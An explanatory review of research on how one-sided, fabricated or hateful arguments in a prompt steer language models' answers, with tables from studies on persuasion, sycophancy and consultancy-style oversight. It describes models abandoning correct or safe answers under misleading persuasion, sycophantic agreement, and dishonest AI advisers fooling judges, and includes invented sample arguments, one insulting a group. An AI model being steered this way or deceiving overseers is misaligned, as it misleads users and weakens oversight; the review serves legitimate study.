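# How false and hateful one-sided arguments affect the answers of language models

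## What counts as a false or hateful one-sided argument

A large language model answers a question by continuing the text it is given, so its answer depends on whatever other text came with the question. When a few arguments for one side of a disputed question are placed next to it, many models favour that side more often than they otherwise would. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, showed this for five models, using only arguments that had passed a manual check for false information, and left arguments containing deliberate misinformation and hate speech to future work. Whether those arguments also change models' answers matters to anyone building a model that takes in text from strangers, because a person who wants to manipulate a chatbot has no reason to stick to the truth.

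### How a prompt changes an answer

The prompt is all the text a model receives before it starts to answer. It includes the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and any documents that software has added. The user may never see these documents, which usually come from retrieval, a step that fetches pages (often from the web) and adds them to the prompt.

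The model writes its answer in tokens, each a short word or part of one. For every next token it computes a probability for each candidate, given the whole prompt and the part of the answer already there. The probability of a complete answer *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The formula does not distinguish between parts of *x* that are a question, evidence or propaganda. Training can teach a model to handle them differently, but all of *x* enters the same calculation. The arguments have no lasting effect on the model, and removing them from the prompt restores the earlier probabilities.

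Steering is a change in a model's answer toward a viewpoint, caused by text in the prompt. Two prompts are enough to measure it. The first contains only the question and gives the model's baseline answer, and the second adds the arguments. Researchers often speak of "persuading" or "convincing" a model to describe this change in output, without implying anything about belief.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a view because the user holds it, whatever the reasons given. It can look like steering by argument. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as putting agreeableness ahead of accuracy, and attributes it largely to training that rewards the answers users prefer. If someone writes "I want this street closed, don't you?" and the model agrees, it does so without having been given an argument. If the message also includes a reason, the model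 may agree because of the reason, because the user holds the view, or both.

Developers also put models through safety training, which is further training on examples and ratings of good and bad answers that teaches a model to decline dangerous requests and avoid abusive language. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers combine safeguards in training with safeguards at deployment and monitoring after release, so that one failure does less damage. A refusal, an answer in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks, can be a good baseline on a disputed question. Cisneros-Velarde counts both refusals and answers that give both viewpoints as neutral, so a move from neutral to "yes" is steering even though neither answer is an error.

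Refusing to write bad arguments is a different ability from resisting them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told four models to argue for conspiracy theories in conversations with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complied in only 21% of its conversations. This is good evidence about what the model will write, but it doesn't show whether the model's own answers would change if somebody else's conspiracy arguments were in the prompt.

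### One-sided, fallacious, false

A polemic question is a disputed question with reasonable arguments on both sides and no single answer established as correct. A one-sided argument gives one or more reasons for a viewpoint and leaves out the reasons against it. The philosopher Douglas Walton has treated this idea most fully. *One-sided arguments* (van Laar, 2005) quotes his description of an argument that "continually engages in pro-argumentation for the position supported" and keeps rejecting the other side's case. A balanced argument considers both sides and judges which is stronger as a whole.

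Walton, in *One-Sided Arguments* (1999), grants that bias is normal in everyday argument and that finding it is not enough to call an argument fallacious. For Walton, one-sidedness becomes a fault when the parties are supposed to be having a balanced exchange. Nobody expects a salesperson to list the product's defects, and voters who hear one candidate can also hear the other. The website Fallacy Files treats both advertising and campaigning as biased but not fallacious. Peter Suber's *The One-Sidedness Fallacy* is stricter and applies the name to any case of giving reasons for a thesis without considering the reasons against it.

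Under Walton's test, a language model can give a faulty answer even when its sources are not at fault. A person who asks a chatbot a disputed question may well want balance, but the documents in the prompt may come from advertisers and campaigners, who had no obligation to provide it.

Van Laar offers a more exact rule. When somebody supports a statement S with a reason T, a critic can ask why T is true and why T supports S. An argument is one-sided as long as a question of either kind remains open, and it is fallacious only if the arguer claims to have won anyway. His example is the American case about Iraq in 2002, when Vice President Cheney presented thousands of seized tubes as proof that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding a nuclear weapons programme. The tubes existed, but the step from T to S was weak. Nuclear scientists thought the tubes too narrow, too thick and too long for centrifuges,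 and they seemed suitable for building rockets. Officials repeatedly failed to disclose this in full.

Falsehood and one-sidedness are separate properties, since a one-sided argument can be entirely true and a careful survey of both sides can include a false claim.

### Deliberate misinformation and hate speech

Deliberate misinformation means false claims presented as true by someone who knows or intends them to be false. Official documents mostly call it disinformation. The United Nations' *Information Integrity on Digital Platforms* (2023) distinguishes it from ordinary misinformation by intent, since disinformation is meant to deceive and inflict harm, while people spread misinformation in good faith. Usage is not settled, however. According to the United Nations' earlier *Countering disinformation for the promotion and protection of human rights* (2022), two UN bodies, UNESCO and the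 International Telecommunication Union, use the word for false or misleading content that can cause specific harm, whatever the motive. The harm condition matters a good deal in law, but a test of a model can leave it out because a claim in the prompt can be a lie without being harmful.

Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as religion, ethnicity or sex. This follows the working definition in the UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech, which covers attacks and "pejorative or discriminatory language" about people "on the basis of who they are". The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines "pejorative" as prejudiced, contemptuous or demeaning, and adds disability, sexual orientation and others to the list of identities. The UN definition is not a legal one and covers more than the incitement that international law prohibits.

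The definition also applies only when the targets are people. It excludes scorn for a state, a public official, a religious leader or a tenet of faith. Many arguments about politics and religion express this kind of scorn, and a researcher who classified them as hateful would be measuring the effect of rudeness about institutions.

Misinformation and hate speech overlap, since people often spread lies about minorities. But not all misinformation is hateful, and a hateful insult may make no factual claim.

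### One street, four arguments

Suppose a city council must decide whether to close Mill Street, an invented street, to cars. It has tried a closure for three months. Compared with the three months before, road injuries on Mill Street fell from six to none, while on Canal Street, where the traffic went, they rose from two to nine. Shops on Mill Street took 9% less money. The prompt asks, "Should the city close Mill Street to cars?" and includes one of these arguments for "yes":

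| Version | Argument in the prompt |
|---|---|
| True | "The pavement on Mill Street is so narrow that a wheelchair and a pram cannot pass each other. Without cars, both could use the roadway." |
| Misleading by omission | "During the trial closure, road injuries on Mill Street fell from six to none." |
| Fabricated | "The National Street Safety Institute found that the trial closure cut road injuries on Mill Street and Canal Street combined by 70%." |
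| Hostile to a group | "Most drivers on Mill Street belong to group G, and people of group G are too stupid to drive." |

The pavement argument is one-sided because it leaves out the income the shops would lose, which is a separate reason against closing the street. But the reason it gives is true and does support closing the street.

The omission is worse in the second version. Its one sentence is accurate, but the missing Canal Street figures would invalidate the inference that a reader will draw from it, since injuries on the two streets together rose from eight to nine. A critic who checked only whether the reason was true would find nothing wrong. Deceiving people with true statements is called paltering. Costello and colleagues suspect that it occurred in their own study, where a model told to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate claims still raised people's belief somewhat.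 They distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion.

The fabricated version includes an explicit claim that the second version only implies, and attributes it to an institute that does not exist. This makes it hard to compare with the other versions in an experiment, because if it changed a model's answers the most, the cause might be the official-sounding source or the precise percentage.

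The hostile version has a similar problem, because it contains both contempt and a false generalisation about how people drive. If it changed a model's answer less than the pavement argument did, a researcher could not tell which of the two was responsible. To find out, the researcher would need a fifth argument that is equally false but insults no group, such as "Most drivers on Mill Street have never passed a driving test."

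### False premises and false conclusions

All four arguments support the same conclusion, which reasonable people could accept or reject. The fabricated one is a false premise for a debatable conclusion. If the question is instead "Did the trial closure reduce road injuries on the two streets combined?", the correct answer is no, and the same sentence about the institute supports a conclusion that is also false.

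Most experiments are of this latter type because researchers can mark the answers. Tan and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on professional knowledge and on safety. They recorded a model's first answer and then tried to change it over three rounds of appeals. When the first answer was correct, they argued for a plausible wrong option, which is called misleading persuasion. When it was wrong, they argued for the right option, which is called corrective persuasion. The flip rate, calculated separately for correct and wrong first answers, is the share that change after persuasion. A high flip rate under misleading persuasion indicates gullibility, and a low one under corrective persuasion indicates stubbornness.

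The flip rate, which is easy to confuse with accuracy, is the share of initially correct answers that a model abandons. On the knowledge questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered 55.85% correctly and, after three misleading rounds, had abandoned 51.08% of those correct answers. This left its accuracy at 0.5585 × (1 − 0.5108), or about 27%.

No such score exists for Mill Street. A model that changes its answer from "no" to "yes" because of the pavement argument may be doing just what it should. If it changes its answer because of the invented institute, something has failed, even though the answer is the same. Researchers can instead compare how much each argument steers the model. The nearest established measure is the truth advantage, which is how much more persuasive arguments for true claims are than comparable arguments for false ones. Costello and colleagues looked for a truth advantage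 in people. The measure is about whether the claim being argued for is true, so a polemic question needs a version that compares true and false premises for the same conclusion.

Results on arguments for false conclusions probably apply only in part to arguments with false premises. A model may have seen the correct answer to a medical question many times in training, which could help it resist a misleading argument, but it may have no such knowledge to counter a false premise about a street closure. An argument for a false conclusion can also have true premises. Tan and colleagues describe checking whether an appeal supported its target answer, not whether each sentence in it was true.

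Hate can likewise appear in a premise or in the conclusion. An argument that uses an insult to group G to support closing Mill Street to cars has a hateful premise but an ordinary policy conclusion, and many people could want the street closed while finding that argument repellent. "The city should bar members of group G from Mill Street" is a hateful conclusion, even if someone argues for it using only accurate accident figures. A model might refuse to endorse the ban whatever arguments came with it, so its refusal would be little evidence of whether contempt for group G in the prompt changes its answer on closing the street to all cars.

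### Intent and its traces

Misinformation is deliberate when its author means to deceive, but a language model receives only the text. Suppose a lobbyist invented the 70% figure, or an official misread a table and wrote the same sentence in good faith. The two prompts would be identical, so the model would assign the same probabilities to its possible answers. The author's intent can affect those probabilities only through traces in the text, such as an invented citation, a sponsor's name or the tone of a sales pitch.

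People use traces of this kind. Psychologists call the habit epistemic vigilance, which means monitoring how reliable a speaker is and what the speaker wants. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that people consider scientific research less credible once they learn it was privately funded. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that models need a similar capacity because people write with their own intentions and incentives.

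But someone can delete the sponsor's name before the text reaches a prompt, and readers must be able to check a citation to discover that it was invented. A model with a search tool can look for the National Street Safety Institute and find nothing. A model without one can rely only on what it learned in training, and it may have trouble telling a made-up institute with a plausible name from a small real one.

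## How truthful one-sided arguments change a model's answer

Cisneros-Velarde tested how accurate arguments affect models' answers, which makes the effect of false or hateful ones easier to interpret. The experiment used 132 single-sentence arguments, all checked for accuracy. They support viewpoints on 30 controversial questions (10 historical, 11 political and 9 religious), with three to seven arguments for each question.

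One of the questions is whether the Great Schism, the medieval split between the Eastern and Western churches, was a good religious event. The three arguments that it was are that the split let distinct Christian traditions develop, preserved the original Creed in the Orthodox churches, and restrained the popes' claims to power in the East. A historian could accept all three and still think the split was a disaster.

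### Eight versions of each prompt

Cisneros-Velarde tested five models that anyone can download: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and Google's Gemma 3 4B. The number before each "B" is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

The models had to answer "yes" or "no" in half of the versions and "I agree" or "I disagree" in the other half. Some versions asked the question directly, while others stated that the Great Schism was a good religious event and added "Right?" or "Do you agree?"

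The arguments came in two layouts. The block layout lists them one after another before the question. The dialogue layout presents them as earlier turns of a conversation in which the user asks the model to confirm each argument and the model agrees every time. The model did not write these replies; they are part of the prompt.

For each version, Cisneros-Velarde collected 50 responses and kept the majority label. A response was labeled positive if it supported the viewpoint, negative if it opposed it, and neutral otherwise.

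### How many answers changed

The published results are percentages, and with 30 questions each question is worth 3.33 points. Converted to counts, these are the questions with a positive answer when the prompt contained no arguments, a block of arguments, and a dialogue:

| Model | Yes/no, direct (none / block / dialogue) | Agree/disagree, direct (none / block / dialogue) | Agree/disagree, confirmation (none / block / dialogue) |
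|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 / 18 / 5 | 1 / 12 / 17 | 2 / 5 / 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 / 13 / 13 | 1 / 14 / 13 | 2 / 4 / 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 / 12 / 13 | 1 / 5 / 9 | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 17 / 5 | 0 / 19 / 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 / 13 / 11 | 0 / 3 / 12 | 1 / 4 / 15 |

When given a block of arguments, gpt-oss-120b answered "yes" to 18 questions (60%), up from 4 (13.33%). Nine of the 14 new "yes" answers had been neutral and five had been "no". Presenting the same arguments as a dialogue added only one "yes" overall, though it also turned six "no" answers neutral.

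The arguments raised the count for every model in all three columns. The 30 combinations of model, wording and layout give 900 before-and-after comparisons. The answer moved toward the viewpoint in 297 of them, moved away in 26 and did not change in 577. The share of positive answers rose from about 6% to about 33%. The direction of the effect is clear, but because the same 30 questions recur throughout, this is far weaker evidence than 900 separate questions would be.

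Most answers still did not become positive. Models agreed with the viewpoint on more than half of the questions in only four of the 30 combinations. Neither layout was reliably stronger. When asked directly, Gemma agreed with the viewpoint on 3 questions after a block and 12 after a dialogue, while Mistral agreed on 17 after a block and 5 after a dialogue. A developer who tested Gemma only with blocks might conclude that it was hard to steer.

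The table omits yes/no confirmation questions because they produced no steering. All five models were neutral on all 30 questions before seeing any arguments. Afterwards, none of those answers became positive, and one Mistral answer became negative. This is weak evidence of resistance to the arguments. Llama 3.3 and Gemma were never neutral on the direct questions, so perfect neutrality from five such different models probably has more to do with the word "Right?" or with how the responses were labelled.

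Giving a model more arguments did not clearly change more of its answers. In the case where gpt-oss-120b gained 14 "yes" answers, the gains came on 4 of the 10 questions with three arguments, 3 of the 7 with four, 4 of the 7 with five, 1 of the 3 with six and 2 of the 3 with seven. Each question always came with the same number of arguments, so any trend could have come from the topics. Political questions had the most converted answers, or tied for the most, in 15 of the 20 direct-question conditions, but there were also slightly more political questions.

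The 50 responses per question are less informative than 50 independent responses would be. Cisneros-Velarde set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token, so the 50 responses are close to one response repeated 50 times. For a one-word answer, the label changes only when the arguments make "yes" the most probable answer. The table would therefore not show a rise in the probability of "yes" from 5% to 45%, but it could show a rise from 49% to 51% as a change in all 50 responses.

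### Swapping the arguments

Nearly all the baseline answers were negative or neutral, so they could hardly change except by moving toward the viewpoint. Any extra text might have had the same effect. To check this, Cisneros-Velarde gave the models arguments about a different question, either from the same class of topic (for example, another religious question) or from another class.

Arguments from another class did not steer the models toward the viewpoint. With these arguments, the models gave 53 positive answers in the 900 comparisons, against 58 with no arguments and 299 with arguments from the right class. The count was lower than with arguments from the right class in all 30 combinations.

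Swaps within a class gave the same result in 24 combinations and made no difference in six. In four of those six, Mistral and Gemma on direct agree/disagree questions in both layouts, the published figures exactly match those for the original arguments in every category. This seems more likely to be a copying error in the table than a real result.

As a side effect, the swapped arguments made gpt-oss-120b take a side more often on direct yes/no questions, even though they had no bearing on those questions. When the model received a block from a different question in the same class, its neutral answers fell from 17 to 6 and its "no" answers rose from 9 to 18.

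So the relevance of the arguments affects the model's answer. Cisneros-Velarde also rejects sycophancy as the explanation for the steering, but the swap supports this only weakly, because a user who lists three benefits of the Great Schism also reveals which answer they would probably like. Replacing those sentences with benefits of something else removes both the reasons and the hint. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found similar shifts on political claims, toward whichever side the added arguments supported, and took them to imply "a certain degree of sycophancy".

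The swap also doesn't show that the models weigh whether an argument is true. All the arguments had passed the same check, so the swapped ones were as true as those they replaced, and a difference in truth can't explain why they steered the models less. An accurate sentence about the Great Schism wouldn't help someone argue for removing cars from Mill Street, but the invented institute's 70% would be as relevant as any real figure, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a model to discount it.

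Models that prefer relevant text do not necessarily prefer good reasons. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. Eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, played the original poster and judged each reply. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

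People and the models differed partly in how they responded to relevance. Replies that shared fewer words with the original post were more likely to persuade people (an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no association) and less likely to persuade the models (0.91). An argument that persuades a Reddit user isn't necessarily a good one, and the models were judging in a role they had been given. Still, the result is consistent with a model favoring replies that stay close to the topic, even when that closeness doesn't make the argument better.

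A direct test of argument quality needs stronger and weaker arguments about the same question. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, built such a test from 15 appeal cases on which the judges had disagreed. Models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side, and other models acted as judge. Suttle and Lillis also ran trials with a single advocate, and found that hearing two changes what the judge has to do. This is because a model that has only one side's arguments can move toward them without comparing them with any others. All of Cisneros-Velarde's prompts gave only one side's arguments.

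### Assertions and invented assent

Some of the steering may come from something other than the reasons, such as repetition of the viewpoint. Cisneros-Velarde had no condition that repeated the viewpoint a few times in place of the arguments. Tan and colleagues included a repetition-only baseline in their study of misleading persuasion.

The confirmation questions are a partial substitute, because they state the viewpoint once even when the prompt contains no arguments. On agree/disagree questions, this made almost no difference. The five models together gave 6 positive answers out of 150 when the prompt stated the viewpoint and asked for agreement, and 4 out of 150 when it asked directly. Several statements placed before the question might have more effect.

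In the paper's printed example of a block prompt for a direct yes/no question, the sentence "Then, the Great Schism was a good religious event" appears between the three arguments and the question. The agree/disagree example has no such sentence. This could be a mistake in the appendix. But if the models received the prompt as printed, the rise from 4 to 18 for gpt-oss-120b combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of stating the answer outright.

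The dialogue layout has its own problem, the invented replies. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated their effect in 22 downloadable models. Each prompt contained a question such as "Is chess a sport?", a planted "yes" or "no" in the model's name, and then a different question about chess. Armstrong compared the log-odds of "yes" on the second question, which are

ℓ = log p(yes) − log p(no),

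after each of the two planted answers:

κ = ℓ(after "yes") − ℓ(after "no").

A positive κ means that the planted answer shifted the next answer toward it. Because κ is based on probabilities, it also reflects changes too small to alter the majority answer.

The planted word affected every model's answers, but not always in the same direction. In the smallest Qwen3 model, κ was positive for all question pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Cisneros-Velarde also used, it was positive for only 19%, so a planted "yes" usually made the next "yes" less likely. In another Qwen3 model, changing the role in the standing instructions from survey respondent to assistant raised the share of pairs with a positive κ from 12% to 81%.

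The invented agreement in Cisneros-Velarde's dialogues could therefore have helped the arguments in one model and worked against them in another, which may partly explain why neither layout was consistently stronger. The swap doesn't settle whether this happened, because a swapped dialogue has the model agree to claims about a different subject, while Armstrong's paired questions always concern the same one. A better control would keep the Great Schism as the subject and have the model agree to facts about it that favour neither answer, such as its date.

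### Commercial models and fuller arguments

Unlike Cisneros-Velarde, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested leading commercial models in *MillStone*, although newer versions have since replaced them. They took 107 disputed issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website on public debates, along with 517 arguments for and 498 against, all written by people and with citations. Five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered on every issue, and four from OpenAI and xAI answered on the ten issues where the first five disagreed most. Each question had six neutral wordings, and each model answered every wording 15 times under each set of arguments. The results are therefore shares of answers, so partial shifts can be measured.

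Stances generally moved toward the arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split at first on whether historic statues should come down. It favoured removal in 100% of its answers after one-sided arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97.2% after one-sided arguments against it. The wording of the questions gave no hint of what the user thought, so sycophancy is a poor explanation for these shifts. They are better evidence against sycophancy than the swap.

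All five fully tested models had some issues on which one-sided arguments did not change their answers, and four had some on which the answers moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. For example, one-sided arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2% more favourable to a ban.

Much of the effect of a one-sided set of arguments seems to come from the absence of opposing arguments. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, in 100% of its answers when the prompt contained only arguments against the law. When the prompt contained three arguments against and one in favour, the negative share dropped to 6.7%. That is an extreme case, but eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single dissenting argument moved the answers by more than 50%. Triedman and Shmatikov's overall score for "open-mindedness"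 is less useful here because it gives balanced sets of arguments three times the weight of one-sided ones.

Claude Opus 4 also lost its neutrality, as gpt-oss-120b did. With no arguments in the prompt, it refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time, and on 19 of the 107 issues it refused more than 30% of the time. These refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even evenly balanced ones. A model's refusal to answer the bare question therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will do after a web search adds documents to its prompt.

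### What Cisneros-Velarde left untested

With only 30 questions, a difference of one or two questions between models or layouts means little. The one-word answers also differ from ordinary chatbot use, where a model can mention an argument and then qualify it.

Cisneros-Velarde avoided questions with a strong moral component, such as whether human cloning benefits society or whether it is good to harm somebody without reason, because it is hard to find factual arguments about them or, in some cases, any arguments in support. This makes sense in a study of accurate arguments, but the choice of topics matters more for false and hateful ones. It excludes many of the questions on which people use contempt for a group as an argument, and on which safety training might make a model less likely to change its answer.

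Cisneros-Velarde set aside misinformation and hate speech, and three studies from later in 2026 varied other things. Armstrong varied the model's earlier answer, Suttle and Lillis varied the advocate's skill, and Chen and colleagues varied the style and strategy of a reply. None of the three studies compares accurate arguments with fabricated or hateful ones for the same viewpoint.

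## Whether false arguments move models as much as true ones

Researchers can most easily control whether an argument supports a true or a false conclusion when the question has a known answer. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, started this line of work by trying to persuade five models to give up correct answers to easy factual questions. One question was whom a whale swallowed in the Bible. If a model answered "Jonah", the user then claimed that it was Noah. In up to three more turns, the user repeated the claim or argued for it with text written by GPT-4. One argument cites the latest findings of marine palaeontology, according to which the only whale able to swallow a man had died out before Jonah's time.

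After each turn, Xu and colleagues asked the original question again and left this check out of the conversation's history. They counted only the answer to the check, which distinguishes a changed answer from a reply that agrees merely out of politeness. Depending on the set of questions, ChatGPT went along with the falsehood in its reply but still passed the check in roughly a quarter to nearly half of its conversations.

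By the end, GPT-4 had switched to the false answer on 20.7% of the questions it had first got right, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama-2-7B on 78.2%. These results show that false arguments can work. But the study didn't test whether true arguments could move a model from a false answer to the correct one, so we don't know whether they would have worked on ChatGPT about half the time too, or nearly always.

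Later tests added subjects, newer models and other kinds of pressure. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Belief?*, extended the approach to medical questions and social bias. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, retested the flat Earth claim and added four other falsehoods, including 2 + 2 = 5 and a faked Moon landing. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, in February 2026. Every model yielded in at least one test. The newer models withstood appeals to friendship that had worked on their predecessors, but still yielded to philosophical arguments that a system trained on text can't really know anything.

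This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it sounds. Each dialogue ran for 20 turns, and Sokol and colleagues counted a turn as a success if the model endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment in any one of five runs. The users also deliberately offered no evidence about the Earth's shape. An argument that a model can't verify its sources supports a flat Earth no more than a round one, so the experiment measures resistance to pressure rather than to false evidence.

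### Arguing in both directions

Tan and colleagues supplied the missing direction by using corrective persuasion on wrong first answers as well as misleading persuasion on right ones. The knowledge questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of professional subjects such as law and health. The safety questions came from SALAD-Bench, and in each of them one option is the safe answer. These are the flip rates in percent, averaged over seven ways of persuading, one of which only repeats the target answer:

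| Model | Knowledge, corrective | Knowledge, misleading | Safety, corrective | Safety, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.32 | 51.08 | 26.33 | 12.47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.41 | 71.28 | 63.74 | 24.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.74 | 96.65 | 71.65 | 94.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.34 | 95.18 | 90.52 | 80.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.63 | 89.70 | 65.79 | 75.06 |
| Qwen2-7B | 84.95 | 67.75 | 32.82 | 44.08 |
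| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 94.51 | 83.07 | 47.80 | 66.50 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 88.00 | 73.34 | 28.10 | 45.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.19 | 85.77 | 61.07 | 26.58 |

On the knowledge questions, all nine models accepted corrections more often than they gave up correct answers. The gap was 34 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama adopted almost any answer a user argued for, so both of its rates were close to 100%.

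GPT-4o kept nearly half of its correct answers after misleading persuasion. The paper's headline figure of 27.32% accuracy makes the model look easier to mislead than it was, because it is a share of all the knowledge questions, including those GPT-4o had got wrong from the start. The figure is mistakenly described in one passage of the paper as the share of correct answers that survived. Correcting the answers that GPT-4o first got wrong raised its accuracy on all the questions to 93.52%.

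The results were less reassuring on the safety questions, where five of the seven open models abandoned safe answers more often than they accepted corrections toward them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did the opposite, and both changed their answers less in either direction than they did on the knowledge questions. But GPT-4o's corrective rate of 26.33% is based on few cases. The percentages are consistent with there being 472 safety questions, of which GPT-4o initially got 402 right, leaving only 70 to correct.

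None of the nine models is newer than GPT-4o's generation, so these rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. Newer versions are not necessarily harder to mislead. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral pairs, the newer version gave up safe answers more often than the older one.

### Unequal confidence

GPT-4o's 34-point gap between corrective and misleading persuasion may not mean that true arguments are more persuasive, because Tan and colleagues tested the two on different questions. They used corrections only where a model had answered wrongly and misleading arguments only where it had answered correctly. A model is probably less sure of its wrong answers, and if so, equally strong arguments will change more of them than of its correct ones.

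True and false arguments can produce very different flip rates even when they have exactly the same force. Suppose that any argument, true or false, multiplies a model's odds of the answer it supports by four. The model favors its own answer over the user's by 9 to 1 when it is right, but by only 3 to 2 when it is wrong. A misleading argument changes 9 to 1 into 9 to 4, so the model keeps its correct answer. A corrective argument changes 3 to 2 into 3 to 8, so the model switches. Its flip rates would be 100% for corrections and 0% for misleading arguments.

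Models seem to give up their less certain answers more readily. Xu and colleagues estimated confidence from the probability that a model gave to its "yes" or "no". The correct answers that Llama-2-7B kept after reading the false arguments tended to have higher initial probabilities than the ones it gave up.

In the repetition condition, the user asserts that a particular option is correct without giving a reason. Across both benchmarks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together accepted 78.08% of these unsupported corrections and 32.21% of unsupported falsehoods, a gap of 46 points. When the user added evidence, the rates rose to 85.78% and 40.93%, a gap of 45 points. Since essentially the whole gap was present without any arguments, better arguments for the truth can't explain it. It must come from what the models already knew or how sure they were.

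Whether the evidence itself worked better for true answers depends on whether its effect is measured in percentage points or as a share of the answers left to change. In points, it showed no advantage for true answers, adding 7.7 to the corrective rate and 8.7 to the misleading rate. But bare corrections had left only about 22% of wrong answers in place, so the 7.7 points were about a third of what remained, while the 8.7 points were about an eighth of the correct answers left after bare falsehoods. These averages can't show which comparison is fairer, since the wrong answers that remained after repetition may be unusually hard to change.

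Unequal confidence also doesn't easily explain the safety results, where five open models flipped more often in the misleading direction. Either those models were surer of their unsafe answers than of their safe ones, or something about the misleading arguments made them more persuasive to those models. Tan and colleagues recorded the probability of each chosen answer, so one could compare how often a model flips on right and wrong answers it held with equal confidence. That would be a much better test of whether truth helps than the difference between the two flip rates.

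### One adviser with an assigned side

A cleaner design chooses which side to show the model independently of its first answer. In *consultancy*, researchers assign an adviser to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. A judge questions the adviser and then chooses between the two answers. The setup comes from research on oversight, the study of how a person or a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It is also a good test of one-sided arguments, because a model acting as the judge is given arguments for only one side.

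Let *h* be the share of cases in which the judge sides with an honest adviser, one arguing for the right answer. Let *d* be the share in which it sides with a dishonest one. The judge's accuracy is then *h* with honest advisers and 1 − *d* with dishonest ones. If each kind appears half the time, overall accuracy is

accuracy = ½ · h + ½ · (1 − d),

and rearranging gives

h − d = 2 · accuracy − 1.

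The truth advantage is the difference *h* − *d*, which can be calculated from the overall accuracy even when a paper doesn't give *h* and *d* separately. If a judge believes every adviser, its accuracy is 100% with honest advisers, 0% with dishonest ones and 50% overall, so its truth advantage is zero.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer to a judge. The questions were hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories, which the adviser could read and the judge could not. Every question had one run with an honest adviser and one with a dishonest adviser. Model judges were 54% accurate, compared with 48% when they answered without help. Because half the runs were honest and half dishonest, 54% accuracy means the judges sided with honest advisers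 only 8 percentage points more often than with dishonest ones.

That is a small advantage, especially since Khan and colleagues had limited how the advisers could lie. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. A dishonest adviser could still make false claims, but it couldn't pass off an invented passage as a real one. Dishonest advisers still persuaded the model judges almost as often as honest ones did, apparently by quoting selectively. Human judges did far better under the same rules, with 78% accuracy and a truth advantage of 56 points.

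More persuasive advisers also misled the judge more often. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write several versions of each argument and pick the most persuasive one. As the number of versions grew, dishonest advisers gained relative to honest ones and the judge's accuracy fell. Part of this is arithmetic, because the closer an adviser comes to winning every case, the smaller the gap between its honest and dishonest win rates can be. If an adviser argues honestly in half its cases and wins 90% overall, it must win at least 80% of the dishonest ones, which caps the judge's accuracy at 60%.

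Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on more kinds of task and again found consultancy worse than debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers. They also warned that consultancy is easy to beat, because its adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. An accuracy of 54% could therefore mean that the judge almost always followed honest advice and followed dishonest advice nearly as often, rather than that honest advice was useless.

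In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separately tested how honest and confidently wrong advisers affected GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the models judged claims about Covid and the climate. Honest advisers raised the accuracy of both models, and confidently wrong ones lowered it sharply. GPT-4o had presumably read a great deal about these subjects in training, but a single persuasive adviser could still lead it away from the answer it would have given alone.

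The newest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions were about scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Human judges were 51.25% accurate before a consultancy and 48.75% accurate after it. If honest and dishonest advisers were equally common, the truth advantage was about −3 points, which is effectively none.

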